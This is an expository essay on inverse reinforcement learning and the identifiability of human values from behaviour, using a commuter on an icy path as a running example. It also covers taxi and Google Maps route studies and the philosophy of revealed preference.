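The term P(behaviour | R) comes from softmax choice, which makes worse actions less likely but still possible. The zero reward is also no longer a trivial explanation for any behaviour. At θ = 0, the model gives each of the commuter's two walks a probability of one half, so 73 short walks out of 100 would be very unlikely.

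The result is a range of plausible rewards. With a flat prior, the commuter's θ is most likely about 1, and nearly all the probability lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If the modeller instead doubts that the advantage is large and uses a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the most probable θ falls to 0.83. With only ten walks, seven of them short, that prior would lower the estimate from 0.85 to 0.31. A Bayesian modeller therefore also contributes part of the answer, but the contribution is explicit and shrinks as the data accumulate. Ramachandran and Amir also showed, according to Rawat and Rust, that Ng and Russell's method amounts to taking the most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are expected to be zero.

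In this model, a person applies softmax at each junction, scoring every turn by the best route that follows it. Equally good routes can therefore get different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes from A to B. One separates from the others at the start, and the other two share a road before they split. Softmax gives the first route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order, so the probabilities change even though the routes are still equally good. In a larger network, the best route may not be the most probable.

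### The maximum-entropy derivation

Ziebart and colleagues fixed this by assigning probabilities to whole routes. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that feature totals match, and chose the pattern of behaviour with the highest entropy among the many that meet it.

Let ζ be a path, f(ζ) its feature totals, and f̃ the average totals in the recorded paths. The modeller wants a distribution P over paths that satisfies

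Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

and otherwise favours no path over another, which means that it should have the highest possible entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). To maximise under a constraint, one attaches a multiplier θ to each feature, plus a constant c to make the probabilities sum to 1, and sets the derivative to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + c = 0

Here θ·f(ζ) is the weighted sum of the path's features. Solving for P gives

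P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ))

This is softmax choice among entire paths, with θ·f(ζ) in place of the reward. For the walker with two icy stretches, it gives each of the four possible routes a probability of 25%. In the derivation, the weights are only multipliers on a constraint, so interpreting them as what the walker cares about requires a further assumption about him.

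The modeller still has to find θ. The natural choice is the value that makes the recorded paths most probable. Their average log-probability is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

The derivative of the first term is f̃. For the second,

∂ log Z / ∂θ = Σ f(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ) = Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

which is the average feature total that the model expects. Therefore

∇L = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or observed feature counts minus expected ones. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the motorway weight should go up. When the two counts agree the gradient is zero and the search stops, so fitting by likelihood ends up satisfying the original constraint. When actions have certain outcomes, as turns on a road do, L has a single peak, and the search cannot get stuck on a lesser one.

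The commuter's case fits in a small table. The observed count is 0.73 short walks per day. At θ = 0 the model expects 0.50, so the gradient is 0.23 per choice. Adding the gradient to θ at each step gives:

| Step | θ | Predicted share of short walks | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 56% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 67% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 71% | 0.02 |
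| End | 0.99 | 73% | 0 |

The loop ends at ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. With one feature and two options, the softmax formula gives the same number directly and faster. A road network has no such formula and far too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two passes. A backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each road segment, the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from that segment to the destination, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass then starts at the origin and uses those probabilities to calculate how often a driver would cross each segment.

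Giving equal probability to equally good routes can make predictions worse, because it brings back the painted-line problem. If the commuter's icy path split briefly around a lamp post, the maximum-entropy model would count two icy routes and predict too many icy walks. Softmax at each junction does better here, because the lamp post comes after the fork. Transport researchers have long known that routes that share roads are not fully separate options, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) lists several corrections.

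### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered about 13,000 trips on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The reward had 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then gave it the start and end of each remaining trip and had it predict the route.

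On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. At least 90% of the distance matched on 53% of trips, against 43% for the fastest route. The 78.8% figure is an average share of distance, although Rawat and Rust describe it as predicting nearly 80% of paths correctly. Far fewer whole routes were right. The planner from Bayesian IRL, which applies a softmax at each junction, came close, matching 77.3% of the distance on average and at least 90% of the distance on 50% of trips.

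The same group's *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* offers evidence on whether values are worth representing. It compares a reward-based model with models that have no reward function and learn directly which way drivers turn at each junction, given roughly where they are going. The reward-based model, which now also included accidents, congestion and the time of day, matched 82.6% of the distance. The best of the other models matched 62.5%, well below the fastest-route rule. These models have to learn separately for each destination, so most of their estimates rest on very few trips. A reward-based model can use every trip to learn about a dislike of left turns, because that dislike applies wherever the driver is heading.

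The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers modelled how 12,248 Americans spent a day. They measured how many bits each model needed to encode one person's activities, with fewer being better. Their method needed 118.3 bits, compared with 122.6 for a simple model of which activity follows which. Their method also used each person's age and sex and the time of day, which may account for the whole difference. An ordinary day lacks the known destination and fairly clear standard of efficiency that a taxi trip usually has.

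These early methods need a person to list the features. In later ones, a neural network learns the reward from raw descriptions of the situation, and some don't need a model of how the world responds to actions. Rawat and Rust describe a test by Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers disabled two of its legs after training. A policy learned by imitation failed completely. When they instead retrained the damaged robot with a learned reward function, it found a new way to crawl. The proof behind adversarial IRL, the method that produced this reward function, holds only if each action has only one possible outcome and the reward depends on states alone. Few human choices meet both conditions, since people usually care about their actions as well as the results.

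### The economists' version

Economists reached the same formula in a different way. Their dynamic discrete choice models assume that a person always picks the best option, but that the observer can't see everything that makes it best. Option a is worth U(a) + ε(a), where the person knows the "shock" ε(a) and the economist doesn't. For example, if the commuter has a parcel to post one day and the post office is on the gritted path, that path gets a large shock.

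The usual assumption is that shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability that a shock is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). This is a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the proof that softmax follows. Write S for the sum of exp(U(b)) over all the options b. To find the chance that a wins, take each possible total x for option a, multiply its density by the chance that all the other options fall below x, and add up:

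P(a) = ∫ exp(U(a) − x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx

Substituting u = e^(−x) turns this into exp(U(a)) times the integral of exp(−Su) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. So

P(a) = exp(U(a)) / S

and this is softmax with β = 1. More widely spread shocks correspond to a lower β.

When choices come in sequence, U(a) has to include what happens afterwards. Both fields then use the same pair of equations, with γ as the discount on later rewards:

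Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Q is the value of taking an action and then carrying on, and V is the value of being in a state. Economists derive the logarithm as the average value of the best option once the shocks are known. In IRL, it is the most an agent can get if it earns its reward plus a bonus equal to the entropy of its choices. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the economic model matches a 2010 refinement of maximum-entropy IRL, because the original version treats people as too fond of lucky outcomes.

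Because the equations agree, Kang concludes that no record of states and actions can tell the two models apart. But the models have opposite implications for whether to overrule the person. An app that always sent the commuter with θ = 1 down the short path would give her 1 unit a day. If her choices reflect hidden reasons, she takes the gritted path exactly when something makes it better, and choosing for herself gives her log(1 + e), or about 1.31 units a day. She would then lose 0.31 units a day by following the app. But if her 27 gritted walks were mistakes, she gets only 0.73 units a day on her own and would gain 0.27 by following it.

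Rawat and Rust, who helped found the economists' approach, find the hidden-reasons reading more natural because they see no obvious reason why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They do suggest that if finding out which option is better takes effort, entropy can represent that effort. Ziebart's group also accepted that some of the randomness might not be in the driver, and listed information that the driver has and the observer lacks as a possible source.

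More data can sometimes explain behaviour that had looked like noise. When the taxi model included accidents and congestion, the share of the distance it matched rose from 79% to 83%. The two papers may not have used identical tests, but some of the apparent noise was probably drivers reacting to things the first model left out. The commuter's modeller could likewise record which days she had a parcel.

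The economists' assumptions are also made partly for convenience, as Rawat and Rust acknowledge. Gumbel shocks give a simple formula, which normally distributed shocks would not. The shocks must also be independent from one day to the next, but a sprained ankle would keep the commuter off the ice for a fortnight. Even so, models of this kind made accurate predictions in two field experiments that Rawat and Rust cite, published in 2006 and 2026. In both, researchers estimated preferences from the control group alone and then predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. Unlike the Danish car-tax simulations, these experiments provide good evidence that inferred preferences can carry over to new conditions.

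### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application of IRL, which fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Most of the parameters apply to single road segments, so the function can rate a street higher or lower than it would from speed and surface alone. The rest weigh general features such as travel time and road type.

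Google learned a reward function instead of a policy because the reward of each road segment is the same wherever the driver is going. A computer can calculate the rewards once, store them and use them in a fast search for the best route whenever someone asks. A policy would need a separate set of turns for every destination, on a network with about 200 million states.

The main result is a gain of 16 to 24% in "route quality", which measures how often the recommended route was identical to the one the person travelled, on trips the model hadn't trained on.

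| Recommended route | Identical to the route taken, cars worldwide | Identical to the route taken, two-wheelers in nine cities |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| Fastest, with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Best under the learned reward | 49.6% | 55.6% |

The percentage gains compare the last two rows. For cars, the exact-match rate rose by 6.8 points, or about 16% of the starting figure. Exact matching is strict because one different side street counts as a miss. The overlap between the two routes, a more lenient measure, rose only from 0.69 to 0.72 for cars.

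Most of the improvement came from the richer reward function. In the nine test cities, the best model for cars scored 50.3%, compared with 45.5% when its reward function was a simple weighted sum of features. The choice of planner mattered much less. The researchers' own planner behaves like maximum-entropy IRL for the next few turns and then assumes the driver takes the best route from there. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, thinking carefully about nearby roads and roughly about distant ones. But their planner beat the next best one by only about 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to show how drivers think.

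No one asked the drivers whether they liked the recommended routes. The trips also came from people who had Google Maps navigation switched on, and many were presumably following its directions. The model may therefore have partly learned what the app was already recommending.

In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a useful road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch. The reward improves the directions, but it corrects a mistake in the map and has nothing to do with what drivers value. The researchers concede that some of the learned rewards will not reflect people's true preferences.

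Other parameters have a better claim to being values. If drivers regularly accept an extra two minutes to avoid a steep, narrow lane, the lane's low reward measures how much it bothers them, on the same scale as travel time. This is a value in the plain sense of what an outcome is worth to somebody, although here it is averaged over everyone who drove in the region. It is much more specific than a basic value such as security, which might explain the dislike of narrow lanes but would also have to affect choices unrelated to driving. It also doesn't tell us whether the drivers are right to avoid the lane. They may overestimate how long it takes, in which case the model has recorded a mistaken belief as a preference.

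A reward function that reproduces drivers' current routes is adequate for giving directions on today's roads. But Tran and colleagues warn that it can still be a poor guide to how drivers would respond to a new toll or a widened lane. They found that travel research has rarely tested learned rewards against real interventions or applied rewards learned on one road network to another.

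## Can behaviour alone settle what a person values?

A reward function learned from people's current routes can wrongly predict how they will travel after a road is widened, because other reward functions fit those routes equally well. This can happen even when the modeller knows exactly how people turn rewards into choices. Modellers usually don't know this, so far more reward functions fit the same routes.

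Both are problems of identifiability, that is, of whether the data could determine a single answer even in principle. More of the same data doesn't help. So suppose the modeller has watched the commuter for years and knows her whole policy.

### One planner, many rewards

Suppose the commuter has a 10% chance of slipping on the icy path, knows it, and would lose 10 units by falling. Then p × h is 1, and the short path's advantage is 2 − 1 = 1, as before. A second commuter doesn't mind falling but dislikes the icy path itself, so walking it is worth only 1 unit to her, even counting the time it saves. With β at 1, both women take the short path on 73% of days.

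If sand halves the chance of a slip, the first commuter's share rises to 82%, as before, while the second's stays at 73%. A modeller who gave the first commuter the second's reward function would predict her present walks perfectly but get her response to the sand wrong.

The second reward function is a "shaped" version of the first. To shape a reward function, attach any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and set

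R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The person gains the potential of the state she is in and pays back the average potential of the states she moves to. For the commuter, let Φ be 10 for lying on the ice and zero everywhere else, and ignore discounting. The fall now costs her −10 + 10 = 0, and taking the short path is worth 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1. Shaping has moved the cost of falling back to the decision that risks it.

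Kang gives a short proof that shaping never changes the behaviour of a softmax planner. It uses the same Q and V = log Σ exp(Q) as the economists' model. Try adding Φ(s) to every Q. Then V also rises by Φ(s), and

R′(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) (V(s′) + Φ(s′)) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

because the two sums over Φ(s′) cancel. So the new values satisfy the planner's equations for the new reward. Within a state, every action has gained the same amount, which softmax ignores.

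Conversely, two reward functions that produce the same softmax policy in the same world differ only by shaping. Kang credits this 2002 result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to worlds where states and actions vary continuously. Other planners leave different ambiguities. For example, some people are impatient about today but patient about next year, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) derives different shaping formulas for such planners.

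Rawat and Rust point out that a modeller can always choose the member of the family that sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability. For the commuter, the rewards are −0.31 for the short path and −1.31 for the gritted one. This reward function fits perfectly but is useless, because it only restates her policy. It gives every state a value of zero, so where a path leads has no effect, and the model predicts that she will take the short path 73% of the time however the council treats the ice.

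Economists usually pick one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour by fixing the reward of an "anchor" action in each state. Kang describes the anchor as a mere normalisation that rules out no preferences, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The commuter example shows how both can be right. When she is lying on the ice, her only action is to get up. A modeller who sets the reward of that action to zero has assumed that falling is harmless, and gets the second commuter's reward function. That function fits all the present data but predicts her behaviour wrongly once the ice is sanded.

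Sometimes the situation provides a natural anchor for the rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, in which readers who quit get nothing more from the story, so it is reasonable to set the reward for quitting to zero.

Many predictions don't need an anchor. If the council paid each commuter the equivalent of half a unit to take the gritted path, the short path's advantage would fall to 0.5 for both women, and both would take it 62% of the time. Adding a known payment to all the shaped reward functions leaves them equivalent, provided that actions still lead to the same places. It is therefore safer to predict the effect of a toll than the effect of a change in the ice or in the commuters' patience. On patience, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that reward functions which fit equally well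 at one discount rate can rank policies differently at another.

### Stakes and noise

Softmax depends only on β multiplied by utility, so doubling β and halving every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) makes the same point about competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks like an erratic one with a lot at stake. The commuter might have β = 1 and an advantage of 1, or β = 2 and an advantage of 0.5. Sand doesn't separate these two explanations, since 1 × 1.5 and 2 × 0.75 are equal.

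Two residents with identical habits could differ tenfold in how much they have to lose on an icy street. This is mostly harmless when advising one person, because the better path is the same either way. It matters when comparing people, as when a council has only enough grit for one street and wants to know who has more to lose.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration task, where the modeller already knows the reward. One could offer the commuter pairs of cash prizes and count how often she takes the smaller one. But this only helps if her choices on a cold morning are as erratic as her choices between cash prizes.

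### When the planner is unknown too

So far, the modeller has known everything about the planner except its noise level. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. Their modeller knows the person's whole policy and how the world works, and has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. A pair fits if the planner produces the policy when given that reward function. They treat policies as deterministic, but this is a minor restriction because, as they note, the state can include the person's history and a source of apparent randomness.

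"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a reward function, which represents what they value, and a planner, which turns that reward function into a policy, or pattern of behaviour. Its first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function without assumptions about which planners are plausible.

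The problem remains if the planner has to be softmax and only β is unknown, once β may be negative:

| β | Short path's advantage | Predicted share of short walks | Better path for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | Short |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | Short |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | Gritted |

In the last row, the icy path is worse for the commuter, and she tends to choose what is worse for her. If this were true, an app that always sent her over the ice would leave her 0.27 units a day worse off than letting her choose, and one that always sent her the other way would leave her 0.73 units a day better off.

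Her walks are consistent with her being such a person, however absurd that sounds. Asking her what she wants doesn't settle the question, because her answers are behaviour too, and a planner that gets everything backwards would make her say the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show how badly an assistant can do if it has to act without knowing the reward function. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one under a given reward function. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible, and by the first theorem, observation can't rule out that reward function.

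### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, fails here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Three "degenerate" pairs cause the trouble. For the commuter, they amount to these descriptions:

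- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her walks regardless.
- All she wants is to do whatever she does at each moment, and she always succeeds.
- All she wants is to avoid doing whatever she does, and she always fails.

The argument then has four steps.

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy from it with one short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
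2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so these are close to the minimum.
3. From any pair that fits, one can make another by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back. The new pair is about as simple and has the opposite values.
4. A reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is probably well above the minimum.

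Complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the reasonable pair. The first three steps therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which these simple operations have short programs, and most people would accept that assumption.

The fourth step is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann point out how much detail a reasonable pair must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to say how strong this bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgements of rationality involve many arbitrary choices. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a puzzle over gambles. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed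 their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, thousands of years of thinking about rationality have produced no simple method for inferring values from behaviour.

This is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable pair may be very complex, but the policy is complex too, and the argument depends only on how much more complex the pair is. If the commuter's brain contains something close to a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for her behaviour might use them. The degenerate pairs would then need that same program plus a few extra lines, so the reasonable pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann would answer that a reasonable pair contains extra information, because it also specifies how large her mistakes are in every situation. But this information is extra only if no short program can compute her mistakes from her policy, which nobody has proved or disproved.

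The third step doesn't depend on the conjecture, and I find it more worrying. The two minus signs don't necessarily make the reversed pair longer, so the razor may not reject it. A program that looks for the lowest cost is as short as one that looks for the highest reward, and engineers often write planners to minimise cost. In physics, two cancelling minus signs would be harmless because they leave a theory's predictions unchanged. But an assistant takes the reward function out of the pair and uses it with a better planner, so the original planner's minus sign is no longer there to cancel the one in the reward function.

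The result isn't a problem for someone who only wants predictions, because all the pairs that fit the behaviour give the same forecast. A shop that wants to know what customers will buy can use any of them. The argument also doesn't show that there is a true pair we can't identify, since there may be no fact about which pair is right.

### Changing the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the modeller choose the environments in which to watch someone. They assume that the person always acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the state. If the modeller can set up any environment with the same states and actions, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments reveals the reward function as fully as behaviour ever could. Behaviour can't determine the reward's units and zero point, a choice Amin and Singh compare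 to counting in dollars or cents.

The commuter example shows how so few experiments can be enough. Suppose she planned perfectly and the council could set the chance of slipping on the short path. At 50% she takes the gritted path, at 25% she still does, and at 12.5% she takes the short one. Each test halves the remaining range, and after ten tests the modeller knows to within 0.1 percentage points that she switches at 20%. A fall is therefore five times as bad for her as the time saved is good.

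With softmax choice, she doesn't switch abruptly from one path to the other, but two environments can still be enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments, or two discount rates, determine the reward up to a constant. Suppose v is what the short path is worth to her apart from falls. Before the sand, she takes the short path 73% of the time, so v − 0.1h = 1. Afterwards, she takes it 82% of the time, so v − 0.05h = 1.5. Solving these gives v = 2 and h = 10, which separates her impatience (v) from her fear of falling (h).

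The two environments must differ in a way that changes the equation. If the council only repainted the railings, the second equation would be the same as the first. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general condition: the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it differently in the two environments can produce the same new reward function.

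Even when the reward is identifiable, estimating it can take a lot of data. With 100 walks before the sand and 100 after, the 95% confidence interval for h runs from about −3 to 24, so the modeller couldn't be sure that she minds falling at all. Removing the ice completely would be a better experiment. She should then take the short path 88% of the time, and the interval would shrink to roughly 2.5 to 17.5.

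Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of experiment. Their algorithm first tries each available environment, then repeatedly chooses the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested it on simulated agents looking for three goals in 100 mazes. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in rotation did with 100. The version that includes that phase, which has a mathematical guarantee, took about 60 demonstrations to catch up.

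The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze, a softmax agent wanders at random, which shows that it likes all the reachable squares equally. When all the environments carried the same information about the reward, choosing between them did not help, and plain imitation did about as well. If none of the available environments tests some part of the reward, more data from them cannot reveal that part.

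These methods address only the first problem, where the modeller knows the planner. Villin and colleagues assume softmax with a known β, and their guarantees weaken if β is wrong. Changing the ice can't distinguish the rows of the table either. After the sand is added, the three advantages become 1.5, 0.75 and −1.5, and multiplying each by its β gives 1.5, so all three rows predict 82%.

### Inferring values from other values

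People also care about many things they never get a chance to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had to run away from one. He uses the term "value generalisation problem" for the problem of predicting a person's attitude to outcomes about which their behaviour has revealed nothing. A modeller would still face this problem even if they had interpreted every observed choice correctly.

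His solution is that many values serve other values. Someone who wants to avoid flu, and believes that a vaccine helps, will value being vaccinated. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is what o is worth in itself. The sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. In the simple version, Impact(o, x) is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if o doesn't. Both expectations use the person's own beliefs about the probabilities.

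Suppose nobody has seen the commuter wear spikes on her shoes, but she believes they would cut her chance of slipping from 10% to 2%. If a fall is worth −10, the impact of the spikes is (−10 × 0.02) − (−10 × 0.1), or 0.8 units per icy walk, before subtracting the bother of putting them on. This is a useful prediction about something she has never done.

De Font-Reaulx blames the neglect of this structure on utility functions, which represent how much someone values an outcome but not why. An algorithm given data on a woman getting vaccinated might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. This would repeat the confusion between the two commuters by attaching the reward to the means instead of the end. Ordinary IRL can represent the difference because it combines a reward function with a model of what leads to what, and the sand experiment distinguished the two cases without any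 new formalism. But he adds a reason to prefer some shaped reward functions to others before running any experiment, namely that rewards probably belong to basic ends such as health.

His evidence is weaker than he suggests. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but we could predict this just as well from the fact that hardly anybody does. He also says that neuroscience gives "overwhelming" support for the idea that the mind computes expected values in a single currency, but Hayden and Niv dispute this. The approach looks most useful for new technologies and unprecedented disasters, where there are no reactions from other people to base predictions on.

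It doesn't address the second problem, because it assumes that people pursue their ends sensibly. Reversing the sign of every r(o) also reverses the sign of every V(o) and leaves the relations between them intact. The backwards commuter would want to fall and therefore dislike spikes, but would wear them anyway.

### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a modeller can't determine from behaviour alone what is good for a person or what counts as a mistake, and so needs normative assumptions. These can be modest. For example, if the planner is softmax, assuming that β is positive removes the last row of the table. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives softmax from a set of axioms, one of which is that an agent chooses better actions more often. Pitis offers this axiom as a requirement for designing artificial agents. Applied to the commuter,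 it is a claim about her that her walks can't confirm. With this axiom, a value for β and two well-chosen environments, a modeller can determine her reward function up to a constant.

That only works for someone who chooses by softmax. People also make systematic mistakes, and a planner flexible enough to include them brings back more of the ambiguity. Excluding specific degenerate pairs wouldn't help much, because near-copies would remain, such as a pair in which a commuter wants nothing except on Fridays. A list long enough to exclude every near-copy would come close to specifying the right answer by hand.

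Another option is to assume part of the reward function and infer the rest of the model. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, which few people would dispute. With the reward fixed at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, they could infer from the players' serves how likely each player thought different strategies were to succeed. Walking to work has no explicit score, but it would be almost as safe to assume that a commuter would rather not fall.

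People make assumptions like this all the time. Colleagues who see the commuter sprawled on the ice will agree that she didn't want to end up there. Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. A model could learn to imitate the colleagues' verdicts, but it would pick up their assumptions too. Those assumptions may depend partly on culture. A 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

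## Are values facts about a person or an observer's description?

When the commuter's colleagues agree that she didn't want to fall, they may have noticed a fact about her, or they may only share a way of describing people. The difference matters to a modeller who has two reward functions that fit her behaviour equally well. If there is a fact about what she wants, at least one of the functions is wrong, and better evidence might show which. Philosophers call this case underdetermination. If there is no such fact, the case is one of indeterminacy, and the modeller has to choose between the functions on other grounds.

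### Preference as a summary of choice

Many economists have followed Paul Samuelson, who wrote about revealed preference in 1938, in treating utility as a summary of what people choose. On this view, "the short path is worth more to her" is shorthand for how she chooses between paths. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend a strict version. According to Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, it makes three claims:

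- Only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory.
- Two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.
- A theory should represent a person as maximising something.

This position, behaviourism about preference, rules out the backwards commuter, who wants to fall but chooses exactly as an ordinary commuter does. A behaviourist treats the descriptions of the two commuters as the same theory written in two ways.

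Dietrich and List object that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could accept only choices as evidence and still think those choices reveal something else, as the word "revealed" suggests. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental states. Scientists normally accept that unobservable things, such as electrons, exist when their best theories need them. The best theories of decision-making need preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that those exist too.

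Their main example comes from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples explains both choices, but politeness does. He might want his host's approval, or he might want to leave the best apple for someone else. Both motives fit his choices at the table, but they could lead to different choices if he were alone with the bowl. He might also be able to say which one moved him.

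Dietrich and List identify a preference by its role, above all its role in motivating action. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that hypotheses about such roles collapse into hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, the two camps are closer than they seem and disagree only about which outputs count as evidence. Gul and Pesendorfer admit only choices, whereas Dietrich and List also admit what people say and how their brains respond. Schipper, an economist, argues that even standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal, so restricting the evidence to choices would be a problem for conventional economists too.

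### Desires as patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between these two views. He called the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". If someone throws a brick at a man, we can predict that the man will duck, though we could never work this out from the photons and nerve cells involved. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are real because they describe patterns in behaviour. By his definition, data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item.

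He illustrated this with a grid of 900 dots that form five black bars, with some stray dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the grid as "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes far fewer, if there aren't too many exceptions.

The commuter's 100 walks would take 100 bits to list. Someone who knows that she takes the short path 73% of the time could encode them in about 84 bits, plus a few to state the percentage. That percentage describes only a habit, but including her desires shortens the description when conditions vary. For ten levels of grit, a record of her habits would need ten percentages. A model of her values could produce all ten from the chance of slipping at each level and two numbers, 2 for the time saved and 10 for a fall.

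Dennett's definition allows several patterns in the same data. He imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who interpret a woman in different ways and bet on what she will do. They mostly agree but sometimes make opposite predictions. Each wins some of these bets, treats the losses as noise and makes money overall. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett's rival interpretations differ by more than that, because they sometimes lead to opposite predictions.

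Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, held that beliefs are real only if the useful pattern also shows up as structures in the brain. The value signals that neuroeconomists look for would be this kind of evidence for desires. Dennett replied that many small causes can add up to orderly behaviour even if nothing in the head represents the order.

### Charity

An interpreter who wants to know what someone believes and desires has to start somewhere. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing about his mind. The task is to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. David Lewis wasn't offering a practical method. He wanted to know how the physical facts could settle the mental ones, and he proposed six principles that connect them. Two bear directly on values:

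- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his actions have the highest expected utility.
- *Charity*: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, by the interpreter's lights, with allowances for his evidence and upbringing.

Together, these principles rule out the degenerate pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Rationalization excludes the commuter who wants nothing and the one who always fails, because neither has a good reason for her walks. Rationalization allows the commuter who only wants to do whatever she does, but Charity excludes her because hardly anyone has such a desire.

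For Lewis, these principles are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean, so a system of states that doesn't more or less conform to them isn't a system of beliefs and desires. An observer who drops them to be neutral about the commuter's desires is therefore no longer describing desires.

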